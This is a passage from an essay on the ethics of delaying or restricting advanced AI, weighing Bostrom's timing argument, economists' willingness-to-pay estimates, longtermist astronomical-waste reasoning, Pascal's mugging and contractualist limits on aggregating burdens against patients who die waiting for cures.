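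The poor have reason to hurry only if the treatments reach them. One reader pointed out that Bostrom always assumes that everyone gets the longer life. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the acceptable risk under his test would be roughly one in 80,000. This is an extreme case, since drugs tend to become cheap, but someone who cites the poor as a reason for speed needs to explain how they will get the treatments.

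### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper alarming because Bostrom helped found the study of extinction risk and used to stress the interests of enormous future populations, but now counts only people alive today. Bostrom leaves other views for later work. Häggström fears that policymakers will take the conclusions as advice, and that if anyone complains, Bostrom can say he was merely exploring one assumption.

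Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom conceded that people may well quote the paper that way. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more plausible view and its implications are worth working out. This is a fair defence of writing the paper, but it means nobody should cite the results as Bostrom's considered opinion on when to launch.

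Both critics also object that Bostrom leaves out most of what living people care about, including that their children have good lives and that the world goes on after them. Häggström suspects that ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He also complains that the paper never mentions consent. Kulveit adds that in Bostrom's analogy the patient's wishes play no part in the decision to operate.

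Bostrom answers that concern for children and concern for parents roughly cancel out, and that a surgeon can explain the odds without making the patient's decision. But nothing similar offsets a wish for humanity to continue, and that wish needn't be strong to change the result. One reader recalculated the case with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. If people would give up a tenth of their expected 1,120 years for the sake of later generations, the launch would move from eight months away to eleven years, and the risk at launch would drop from almost 19% to about 6%. The same reader found that an entry of 14.3 years in Bostrom's first table of waiting times should be about 31, though the error doesn't affect his overall conclusions.

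That reader also compared a 97% chance of killing everyone with killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom's first test would approve of both because, as he notes, his probability of doom could equally stand for the share of humanity that dies. Almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous, and the reader argued that the 97% chance of killing everyone is worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the test only shows when life expectancy goes up, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. He is right that the two cases differ, but he concedes that a higher life expectancy can't by itself justify a launch, and most of his models maximise little besides life expectancy.

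Other readers argued that people might be able to live much longer without superintelligence, either through conventional research on ageing or by having their bodies frozen in the hope of later revival. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would change how long we should wait. He thinks it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. He expects little from either approach soon, since longevity research has been slow and few people choose to be frozen. His critics complain that he models the effect of a medical breakthrough without estimating how likely it is. This omission matters because how much people lose by waiting depends on what medicine can do without superintelligence.

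Death is also the worst possible outcome in the models. One reader imagined a small group controlling superintelligence and keeping everyone else in permanent servitude. Even a modest chance of a fate worse than death would make an early launch less attractive, especially for a young person who would otherwise have a good life.

### What economists would pay

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to run it. In the simplest version of his model, society should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the ratio of growth to risk. He assumes that a year of life is initially worth about six times a year's consumption.

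The result depends on how much people value extra money as they get richer. If every doubling of income is worth the same to them, society should run the AI for 40 years, with incomes rising 55-fold and a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the one before, society should stop after about four and a half years, with incomes up by 57% and a total risk of a little over 4%. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, and extra income benefits them less. Bostrom notes in his summary of Jones's work that people should tolerate far more risk if the AI also lowers mortality. Their gain is then more life, which doesn't lose its value the way extra consumption does.

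Jones asked a different question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). His starting point is the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. At the $10 million that American regulators use, avoiding a 1% risk is worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head in the United States. If the danger extends over 20 years, this comes to $5,000 per person a year, or between 5% and 6% of output. Jones notes that during the Covid pandemic Americans in effect gave up about 4% of output to reduce a mortality risk of around 0.3%. The method becomes unreliable for large risks. Avoiding a 10% risk would be worth $1 million on this reckoning, and most people couldn't pay that.

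Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply the same reasoning to governments in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They consider a ten-year programme, including research on AI safety and protection against pandemics, that would cost the United States less than $400 billion. They expect it to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. For 330 million Americans, that saves

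0.001 × 330 million = 330,000 lives

in expectation, at about $1.2 million each. At $10 million a life the benefit is $3.3 trillion, more than eight times the cost, without counting foreigners or anyone not yet born. Shulman and Thornley think governments should base such spending on what their present citizens would pay. They argue that a policy which imposed much heavier burdens for the sake of the distant future would be unacceptable in a democracy.

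These calculations strongly favor reducing the danger, while the critic of the ten-year pause thought it would do far too much harm. They differ mainly because Jones, in his second paper, and Shulman and Thornley consider spending money on safety, whereas a delay may lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Suppose AI would have prevented every death in the coming year. The average person has a 0.75% chance of dying that year, so at $10 million a life, the delay costs about $75,000 per person. The lives saved by the added safety must also be valued at $10 million each, so that figure cancels out and the break-even reduction in risk is again about 0.7 percentage points.

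A research programme that lowers the risk by 0.1 points could thus be an excellent investment, while a one-year delay that lowers it by the same amount would cause more deaths than it prevented. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of the year's deaths, a reduction of 0.07 points would be enough to offset the lives lost to the delay. The delay would then be worthwhile too, provided that the other goods people gave up by waiting were worth less than the remaining 0.03 points, or about $3,000 per person.

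## Future generations and very small probabilities

If only people alive today count, a year's delay in advanced AI must lower the risk of catastrophe by up to 0.7 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it causes. But extinction would also prevent all later generations from living. If they count too, a far smaller fall in risk is enough, and the deaths of patients waiting for a cure barely affect whether the delay is justified.

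### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people the future could hold. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each supported ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once, about twelve trillion times the present population. Each century of delay in settling the supercluster would then lose about 10²³ possible lives, or more than ten trillion a second. Bostrom also considered minds that run on computers. He divided the computing power that engineers might one day get from a star, 10⁴² operations a second, by the 10¹⁷ he assumed for a human brain. On that basis, the loss is about 10²⁹ possible lives a second.

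These figures seem to make speed urgent. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses only a small part of the future while extinction loses all of it. Suppose that the future could last *T* years and that every year of it would be equally valuable. A delay of *d* years loses the fraction *d*/*T* of that value, so it breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by

*r* = *d*/*T*

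If *T* is one billion years, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom puts the acceptable delay at over ten million years because galaxies last for billions of years. A one-year delay would break even if it lowered the risk by one in a billion. When only living people count, it would have to lower the risk by 0.7 percentage points, nearly seven million times as much.

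At most 62 million patients would die because of a year's delay. The delay would also lose 10²¹ possible lives in the supercluster, so the patients' deaths make up less than a ten-trillionth of the total loss. A government that followed this calculation would make the same decision even if no patients died.

Bostrom's result holds under different ideas of what makes a life good, including those that value friendship or noble character, as long as one adds up the good in different lives and doesn't discount the future heavily. Heavy discounting would shrink the numbers, but it is hard to defend because, at 3% a year, one death today would matter as much as 2.6 million deaths five hundred years from now.

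### Whether possible people count

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad retells Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse, although it kills only slightly more people, because it also prevents all the lives that would have followed. The second war would also end art and science, so someone could agree with Parfit without counting every possible future person.

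Defenders of the person-affecting view reply that leaving a galaxy empty harms no one, because people who are never conceived miss nothing, whereas the woman with cancer exists and will lose years of her life. The view leaves out nearly everyone in the distant future, because a major policy changes who meets whom and which children they have. As Bostrom points out, the people of a later century would then be different individuals, so the policy makes none of them better or worse off.

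Suppose a government buries toxic waste cheaply and the waste poisons people in 2300. If the policy also changed who was born, its victims would never have existed without it, so it hasn't made them worse off as long as their lives are worth living. On a strict person-affecting view, the government therefore did nothing wrong to them. That conclusion is awkward, but so is counting possible people fully, because a couple's decision not to have a happy child then becomes a loss comparable to a death.

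One critic of delaying AI tests how much people care about the survival of the species by imagining two futures. In one, everyone alive gets a hundred years in a utopia and dies painlessly, and then intelligent aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, but new humans replace them. The critic suspects that most people would choose the first. They probably would, but that shows only that they care more about avoiding terrible suffering than about the species. They might still reject a 1% risk of extinction as the price of getting medicines sooner.

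The critic in the 2026 exchange about the word "harm" also objected that Bostrom's numbers make everyone alive today count for almost nothing. He said he would reject such a morality even if he thought AI was more dangerous. A defender can answer that each living person still counts as much as each future one, and that there are just far fewer people alive now. Giving future people less weight does little to answer the objection. If each of 10²³ possible lives counts for a billionth of a present life, together they still count for 10¹⁴ present lives, about 12,000 times the number of people alive.

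One way out is to value humanity's survival without multiplying by the number of possible people. Suppose someone thinks it matters *K* times as much as the lives of everyone now alive, however many descendants we might have. The 0.67 points that a year's delay needed at a 10% risk then become

0.67/(1 + *K*)

The delay must lower the risk by about 0.34 points if *K* is 1 and by about 0.07 points if *K* is 9. Choosing *K* is a matter of judgement, but this approach gives extinction serious weight and still lets the number of patients who die affect the decision.

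### Whether AI could be our successor

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) doubts that anyone can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, when experts can't agree on what a housing law will do in twenty years. Charlie Guthmann replied in a comment that some long-term predictions are easier than others. For example, someone watching the first humans five million years ago couldn't have foreseen much of history, but might have guessed that humans would dominate and chimpanzees would decline. Guthmann added that it is inconsistent for Barnett to claim ignorance of AI's harms while treating its medical benefits as certain.

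Barnett's main objection is that AI systems that destroyed humanity might settle the galaxies themselves. A takeover would then kill eight billion people, but the future would still contain intelligent life. He accepts Bostrom's reasoning for a giant asteroid that could end intelligent life on Earth for good.

Barnett would therefore weigh those eight billion lives against the lives that AI could save. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because too many patients would die waiting.

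A utilitarian who wants to delay AI for the sake of the far future therefore needs the further premise that a future run by AI would be worse than one run by people. One possible reason is that AI might not be conscious. A civilisation of machines could then be what Bostrom, quoted by Barnett, calls "a Disneyland without children". Barnett sees no reason why only biological brains could produce moral value. Dylan Richardson, another commenter, thinks there are many more possibilities than AI simply being conscious or not. AI systems might have only brief flashes of experience, or might mostly suffer.

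AI might also want things that we would consider worthless. Supporters of delay argue that we share genes and culture with our grandchildren but not with machines. Their opponents answer that AI learns from human writing, and that every generation gives way to one with different values. Nobody knows which side is right about AI in general. But if AI systems had killed eight billion people, that would be strong evidence of how they treat other beings, so comparing them to grandchildren seems too generous.

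Barnett also wants supporters of delay to show that it would permanently change who controls the future. If people will eventually lose control to AI anyway, a delay preserves human control only briefly on an astronomical timescale. A commenter, Denkenberger, replied that the stakes would still be enormous even if eventual loss of control were 99.9999999% likely. With 10²³ possible lives, the remaining one-in-a-billion chance still amounts to an expected 10¹⁴ lives. This reply works only if a human-controlled future would be better than an AI-controlled one. If the AI-controlled future might be better, the same calculation could be a reason to move faster.

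Toby Tremlett gave a more practical reply. Someone might use AI to design a virus that kills everyone before machines can maintain themselves. The power stations would then fail, and the AI would stop too. That outcome would be as final as the asteroid, so a supporter of restriction could argue for preventing it without assuming anything about the value of AI successors.

### Pascal's mugging

Once a chance of one in a billion can decide a policy, it is hard to know where to stop. Suppose a stranger tells a health minister to close every cancer laboratory in the country, at a cost of one million lives. Otherwise, he says, he will use a secret device to prevent 10²³ people from ever living. The minister thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁵, that he is telling the truth. The expected loss if she ignores him is

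10⁻¹⁵ × 10²³ = 10⁸

or 100 million lives, so a minister who simply maximised the expected number of lives would close the laboratories. If she thought his story a million times less likely, he could make the number a million times bigger.

Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Fanaticism is the view that a large enough gain or loss, however improbable, outweighs any ordinary one. A government that accepted this view could impose almost any burden on patients, because nobody can prove that a danger has no chance of being real. It could just as easily reach the opposite decision, because one of the patients might have grown up to prevent a different extinction. The minister's decision would depend on whether that is more likely than the stranger's story, which she can't tell.

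Rejecting fanaticism by ignoring very small risks also has a drawback, because those risks can add up. Suppose governments ignore every risk below one in a million, and a thousand laboratories each plan an experiment with a one-in-two-million chance of killing everyone. This rule allows each experiment, but together they carry a risk of about one in 2,000, or roughly four million expected deaths among people now alive.

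A second problem arises even without a fixed cutoff. Most people would prefer a 99% chance of saving ten million lives to saving one million for certain. If each further gamble cuts the probability by 1% of its value and multiplies the lives by ten, each looks better than the last, but after 2,300 steps the chance of saving anyone is below one in ten billion. Someone who refuses that last gamble must either say that at some step a 1% cut in probability outweighed ten times as many lives, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better. Even so, an arbitrary cutoff seems less bad than obeying the stranger, provided that governments apply it to the thousand experiments together rather than separately.

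### Thorstad's corrections

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, disputes the huge numbers instead of the tiny probabilities. He accepts that possible people count fully but argues that the usual calculations greatly exaggerate how many of them we can expect to save.

He starts with a 2013 calculation by Bostrom, who supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, making 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100 million would then save 100 million lives in expectation. But this is the risk of extinction at any point in those billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even one chance in 100 million of surviving them all, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. Many of the people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.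 The seemingly tiny reduction in Bostrom's calculation therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century, mostly in centuries we can't control.

Thorstad's second point is that people who survive AI may die of something else. Let each century of human existence have the value *v*, and let the risk of extinction be *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

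If the risk is 20% in every century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. Lowering this century's risk from 20% to 19% then adds 0.01*v*/0.2, or 0.05*v*, where *v* is the value of one century. That is five years of human existence. Bostrom valued the same reduction at over ten million years.

With Thorstad's figure, patients' losses again affect the result. Five years of life for 8.3 billion people is about 41 billion years. If a one-year delay takes 40 years of life from each of 62 million patients, the loss is about 2.5 billion years, so the delay must lower the risk by roughly 6 percentage points to make up for this.

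Thorstad's third correction accounts for falling birth rates. Under one projection he cites, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. With 30 billion future lives, a year's delay would need to lower the risk by about 0.15 percentage points to be justified. Such projections are a poor guide to a world with digital minds or cities in space, and he admits they could be wrong.

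The value of reducing risk becomes large again if we are living through what Thorstad calls a "time of perils", in which the risk is high but will soon fall. In *High risk, low reward*, he calculates the value of cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% a century, the cut is worth 160 centuries of human existence. If the period lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth a tenth of one century. Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom or wealth will make humanity so safe so soon. But he sets aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period by managing the other risks, as Bostrom has suggested it might, and this is a serious gap when judging AI restrictions.

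*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that Thorstad's corrections remove only a few zeros from a number with dozens. Even a 1% chance of reaching a safe future with 10²³ people is worth 10²¹ lives. This is a strong answer to anyone who counts possible people fully, and a 1% chance is not especially small. It is less persuasive to someone who caps the value of humanity's survival.

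### Where estimates of AI risk fall

Philosophers don't agree on how small a probability must be before we may ignore it. One in a million isn't small enough to ignore in everyday life, since people fasten their seat belts for car journeys that are less likely than that to kill them. We can estimate that risk from millions of past journeys. But if someone puts the chance of an unprecedented event at one in a billion or one in a quadrillion, no evidence could distinguish the estimate from zero.

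Mainstream estimates of AI risk are much higher than the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% implies about 32 million expected deaths among people now alive, and the median AI researcher's 5% is more than ten times as high. Someone who acts on these estimates may be mistaken about the danger, but isn't acting on a tiny probability. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Barnett's essay, guessed that the chance of human extinction from any cause in the next ten years is one in ten million. Removing that whole risk would save about 830 living people in expectation, so on his estimate only the interests of possible future people could justify a costly slowdown.

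A restriction may also remove only a small part of a large risk. If a coordinated two-year slowdown lowered the risk by one percentage point, a six-week delay might lower it by about 0.06 points, which is far more than one in a billion. But if a supporter could claim only a one-in-a-billion reduction and defended the restriction by pointing to 10²³ possible lives, they would be asking patients to die for the same kind of reason that the stranger gave the minister.

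## Rights and the limits of adding up burdens

A break-even calculation adds up the losses of different people. A patient who dies waiting for a drug counts as one life, and so does each person the delay might save. Many philosophers doubt premise 4 of the scale argument, which is that a large enough total makes it permissible to impose the loss on the patient without her consent.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarians choose for a whole society as if it were one person. Robert Nozick illustrated the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). We put up with pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, which makes sense because the same person suffers and benefits. But if a government lets a patient die to make other people safer, she gets nothing in return, and there is no larger being who benefits. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons,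 and Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, counts it among the most forceful objections to utilitarianism. It is less clear that this objection supports the patient's claim, because the people a catastrophe would kill are separate persons too, and nobody else's gain would make up for their deaths.

John Taurek went furthest in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagined that one person needs all of a scarce drug to survive, while five others need only a fifth of it each. He would toss a coin, giving all six an even chance, because no one person suffers five deaths. If he is right, the scale argument fails, but so does the usual case against a slowdown, which relies on adding up the deaths of millions of patients. However, most people would find it very hard to toss a coin if the choice were between one patient and eight billion others.

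T. M. Scanlon's best-known example supports a narrower point. Jones, who works in a television transmitter room, is suffering extremely painful electric shocks after an accident. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which would annoy millions of viewers. Almost everyone thinks they should free him, however many people are watching. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, explains this by holding that an act is right only if we can justify it to each person affected. We therefore compare Jones's complaint with that of one viewer at a time, and no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong.

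### Many small losses and a few deaths

AI restrictions can impose small losses on many people and severe losses on a few. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, many subscribers each lost a somewhat better model for 19 days. A long research slowdown might lead to the deaths of a much smaller number of patients.

Someone who never adds people up has trouble with both. Suppose we can save either one person from death or ten people from quadriplegia. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, thinks that here the numbers may count, although they don't count for Jones. Limited aggregation is the view that we may add up smaller losses only if each is serious enough compared with the largest loss on the other side. Frances Kamm says that it would be disrespectful to let a sore throat decide which of two people we save from death. Alex Voorhoeve worked out a full version of the view, which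 Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets out in steps:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if we can't satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off the person would otherwise be.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. We should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, with stronger claims counting for more.

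*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) uses this rule to explain why many people would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm.

In the earlier example, stopping a project cost 50 million subscribers $200 each, a total of $10 billion. A regulator who values a life at $10 million would let 999 people die rather than impose that cost. Under Voorhoeve's rule, a $200 loss is presumably irrelevant to a death, so the government should stop the project to save even one person who would otherwise certainly die. A small firm that closes because of a restriction has a more serious complaint, but probably still not one that could outweigh a life.

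The patient, by contrast, loses her life, which is as much as anyone could lose. The rule protects her from a restriction that would only spare a billion people a nuisance, such as machine-written advertising, but not from one that would certainly save five other people, because their claims are as strong as hers. A slowdown slightly lowers everybody's risk of death but isn't certain to save anyone, and philosophers disagree about how strong a claim such a small reduction in risk gives each person.

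### A three-year delay

Suppose that a three-year delay cuts a dying patient's chance of survival from 30% to zero, and cuts everyone else's risk of dying in a catastrophe from 10% to 8%. We can judge each person's complaint beforehand, by how much the decision changes that person's chances. The patient's complaint against the delay is then

30 − 0 = 30 percentage points

and anyone else's complaint against going ahead is

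10 − 8 = 2 percentage points

If we may only compare one person with another, the patient's claim prevails whether there are ten people on the other side or eight billion. No delay could be acceptable in this case, because removing the entire danger would lower each person's risk by only 10 percentage points. On Williams's estimate of a 70% risk, a delay would have to remove more than 30 of the 70 points to be acceptable.

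Under limited aggregation, the result depends on whether a 2-point claim is relevant to a 30-point claim. Curran draws a test from Voorhoeve's work. A smaller loss is relevant only if you would be allowed to avoid it yourself rather than save someone else from the larger one. In her example, Harry sees a child choking across a fairly dangerous road. He has to cross, because his own risk of death is tiny. But if his risk were 2 points, or one in 50, and his help would raise the child's chance of survival by only 30 points, most people would probably allow him not to cross. The 2-point claims therefore seem relevant, and we may add them up.

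Even if all of the roughly 186 million people who die in three years were in the patient's position, the delay would cost

0.30 × 186 million ≈ 56 million lives

in expectation, and among the other 8.1 billion people it would save

0.02 × 8.1 billion ≈ 162 million

so the delay wins.

Very small reductions in risk fail Curran's test. She imagines a philanthropist who can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would lower the risk that an AI catastrophe kills a country of 100 million people from ten in ten million to five in ten million, saving 50 lives in expectation. Curran argues that someone who limits aggregation must save the ten patients, because nobody could justify letting another person die to avoid a risk of five in ten million.

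That is a problem for anyone who decides on restrictions one at a time. If a government divided the three-year delay into 26 delays of six weeks, each would lower the risk by about 0.08 points, or one chance in 1,300. A patient who died because of one of them would still have lost her 30 points. If one chance in 1,300 is too small to be relevant, the government could not justify any of the short delays on its own, although it could justify all of them together. Testing the whole policy would make more sense, but companies and governments usually don't know how many extensions they will want.

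### Judging by the outcome

We can also judge complaints by what happens to people in the end. If AI goes ahead and a catastrophe follows, about eight billion people will die, each with a complaint as strong as the patient's. She then has no more at stake than anyone else, and they far outnumber her, so by this standard the delay is clearly right.

This reasoning works so well because it ignores how unlikely the catastrophe was. Zameska describes outcome-based contractualism as weighing the full outcome whatever its probability. But then a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of catastrophe would give people the same complaints as a 10% chance, and the stranger who threatened the health minister would get his way again. In Curran's more ordinary example, a new flight path would save many passengers time but expose the one inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk that a plane will fall on him.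 If we treated his possible death as certain, planes could never fly there.

Most people who judge by outcome discount each complaint by its probability. This discount hardly matters when people face separate risks. If each of 8.1 billion people had an independent 2% chance of being saved by the delay, we could be almost sure that about 162 million of them would be saved and would have full-strength complaints. But if the risk is an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, the delay has a 2% chance of saving everybody and a 98% chance of saving nobody. Every complaint then shrinks to 2 points, the same as when complaints are judged beforehand. Curran concludes that in her philanthropist case the patients' complaints prevail whether judged beforehand or by outcome.

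In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer compares two ways of stopping a comet that would kill millions. In one, a Florida man, Bob Johnson, loses his leg. The other releases a gas with a one-in-40-million chance of killing all 40 million Californians. The expected toll from the gas is one death, and if it were certain that one unknown Californian would die, many people would sacrifice Bob's leg. But with the gas, each Californian can complain only of a one-in-40-million chance of dying. To justify protecting the Californians, we have to add up those tiny complaints, and Steuwer can't find a good reason to add them up here but not for the television viewers.

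Steuwer discusses another way to judge by outcome in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues* (2021). We first ask what claims people would have in each possible outcome. In the example, there is a 90% chance of no catastrophe with or without the delay, an 8% chance of a catastrophe that happens anyway, and a 2% chance of one that only the delay would prevent. In the last case, about eight billion people have full claims to the delay. If we decide which claims are relevant within each case and only then multiply by the probabilities, the total is again 162 million against 56 million.

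Steuwer rejects this method because it can favor curing sore throats over saving a life. Suppose we can either rescue Anne, a miner trapped underground, or cure a great many sore throats, and there is a very small chance that Anne is already dead. If she is dead, nothing competes with the sore throats, so they become relevant, and enough of them outweigh her life. Discounting each claim by its probability before comparing them fails in a different case. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of the 10,000 people on a sinking ship is still alive, but we don't know which one. Each person then has a one in 20,000 chance of being alive, so each claim is discounted so heavily that it may lose to a trivial benefit for others. If we knew which person might be alive, that person's claim would stay strong.

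So the people killed in a catastrophe have complaints as strong as the patient's only on versions of outcome-judging that have serious problems elsewhere. But Curran's result is also uncomfortable, because it makes a 2% chance that everyone dies count for much less than the deaths of 162 million scattered people, although the expected number of deaths is the same. She acknowledges that her argument could also be a reason to give up limits on aggregation, since it would count against much of what governments do to prepare for natural disasters. She suspects that no moral theory can both require us to save someone like Jones, however many people that inconveniences, and let us act against catastrophic risks.

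### Whether it matters that we know the patient

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging complaints beforehand. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes Frick's central example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines.

- The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg.
- The second gives every child a separate 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
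- The third fully protects 999,000 children but can't help 1,000 others, whose names we know.

We can expect about 1,000 deaths from either the second vaccine or the third. Someone who judges by outcome will probably treat them alike and choose the first, so that nobody dies. Frick thinks this overlooks something important. If Ann were the only child, and life with a paralysed leg were worth 8 to her on a scale where full health is worth 10, we would choose the second vaccine for her, because

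0.999 × 10 = 9.99

is more than 8. The same is true of every other child. If one of them dies, we can tell the parents that we did what was best for that child given what we knew. We could never say that to the 1,000 children whom we knew the third vaccine would fail.

The woman with cancer is like those 1,000 children, because the government already knows that people with her diagnosis will lose from the delay. A healthy person is more like Ann. About 186 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die in three years, so the average person has about a 2.2% chance of dying during the delay. If AI would have saved 30% of those who die, the average person's chance of survival falls by about 0.7 percentage points because of the delay, but the delay also raises it by 2 points. On Frick's reasoning, someone who falls ill next year and dies because of the delay has no strong complaint, while the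 woman who is ill today has one that could block the policy.

Rüger thinks this makes knowing who someone is far too important. He imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of them made of weaker glass. We must choose between a shot that kills the hostage in the weak box and 25 shots that permanently disfigure the others, leaving each with a life worth 9.5 out of 10. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, we should save her. If the boxes are opaque, letting the person in the weak box die gives each hostage an expected well-being of about 9.62, compared with 9.52 for saving that person, so Frick would have to let that person die. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change the right answer, and he is surely right. If it did, a government could weaken a patient's complaint against a slowdown by not testing her for cancer.

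Steuwer draws the line better, by whether someone's fate is already fixed rather than whether we can identify the person. A man with an undetected tumour that only a drug that arrives sooner could cure has the same complaint as the woman with a diagnosis. Someone whose future illness is still a matter of chance has only a complaint discounted for that chance. Strong complaints would then extend beyond diagnosed patients, though probably to far fewer people than will die during the delay.

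James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a dilemma that reaches far beyond AI. If we judge by outcome, we can hardly justify most public policies, since they create risks that eventually kill someone. If we judge entirely beforehand, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the two approaches by counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under. Both the patient's death and everyone's interest in not living with a 10% chance of annihilation would then count in full.

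Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that any such theory can work. She argues that many of the principles contractualists propose are really forms of aggregation, and that the rest would forbid all action if applied to everyday risks. The second objection is a problem for both sides of the AI debate. If no one may expose others to any risk of death for the sake of a larger total benefit, then governments may not slow AI and companies may not build it.

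### Infringing a right without violating it

It is doubtful that the patient has a right not to have others delay her cure. Even if she does, someone who believes in such rights could still accept a restriction, as long as the right isn't absolute.

Joel Feinberg gave the standard example of acting against someone's right without doing wrong in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978). A hiker caught in a mountain blizzard survives by breaking into an empty cabin, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture. The owner had a right to keep strangers out, and the storm didn't cancel it, but the hiker did nothing wrong. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's terms, the hiker infringed the right without violating it. Because the right still exists, the hiker probably owes the owner something.

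The cabin case fits companies and subscribers, who lose money or a useful product under a restriction that may save other people's lives. It does not fit the patient well. Suppose the owner is struggling home through the same storm and will die without the food. The hiker is then not permitted to eat it, even if the owner's right to the food is no stronger than before. A second starving hiker would make the decision harder, though neither hiker would need the food more than the owner does.

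In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Thomson argued that small gains to many people don't add up to a reason to infringe someone's claim. Some individual must gain much more than the claim holder would lose. In the worked example nobody gains more than 2 points, so on her view the government could not take 30 points from the patient if she had a claim to them. It could still order companies to withhold a chatbot or make laboratories pay for expensive safety tests. But if a hospital's own diagnostic model was already keeping patients alive, the government could not delete it to make everyone slightly safer.

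### Means and side effects

According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose. On the usual version, the act must not be wrong in itself, the agent must not aim at the harm either as a goal or as a means, and the good must be great enough to justify the harm. In the standard example, one pilot bombs a weapons factory, knowing that some people who live nearby will die, while another bombs those people's homes to frighten the enemy into surrender. Only the second pilot needs the civilians to die, or at least to suffer, for the plan to work.

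A slowdown easily passes this test because the patient's death plays no part in the legislators' plan. If ordinary research found a cure in time and she recovered, the slowdown would protect everyone else just as well, and the legislators would be glad.

Some other restrictions might not pass. An export control that keeps advanced chips out of a foreign laboratory may also keep them out of a hospital, and the patients' loss is then a side effect. But if a government cuts off the hospital's AI services so that angry patients will push their country into signing an AI treaty, it uses their suffering as a means. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow both export controls and sanctions against countries that stay outside. Whether the doctrine permits these measures depends largely on how they are meant to work. The doctrine would also forbid a government to withhold a safe medical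 model to dramatise the dangers of AI.

Passing the test isn't enough to justify a slowdown. Developers who cause a catastrophe don't intend to kill anyone either, and the deadly fumes in Foot's example were only a side effect. The good must still be great enough to justify the harm, which brings back the problem of adding up different people's burdens. The essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* objects to some other moral distinctions because they don't matter in the right way to the person who suffers. The same objection seems fair here, since a patient who dies because of a slowdown loses just as many years whether or not anyone meant her to die, though she may reasonably resent being used more than being outweighed.

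### Rights with a threshold

Nozick treated rights as limits on what anyone may do for the general good, but he left open whether they may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Threshold deontologists think they may, so that the government may not kill one person to save two, or perhaps even a hundred, but may do so to save a million. Human extinction would exceed any threshold anyone has seriously proposed.

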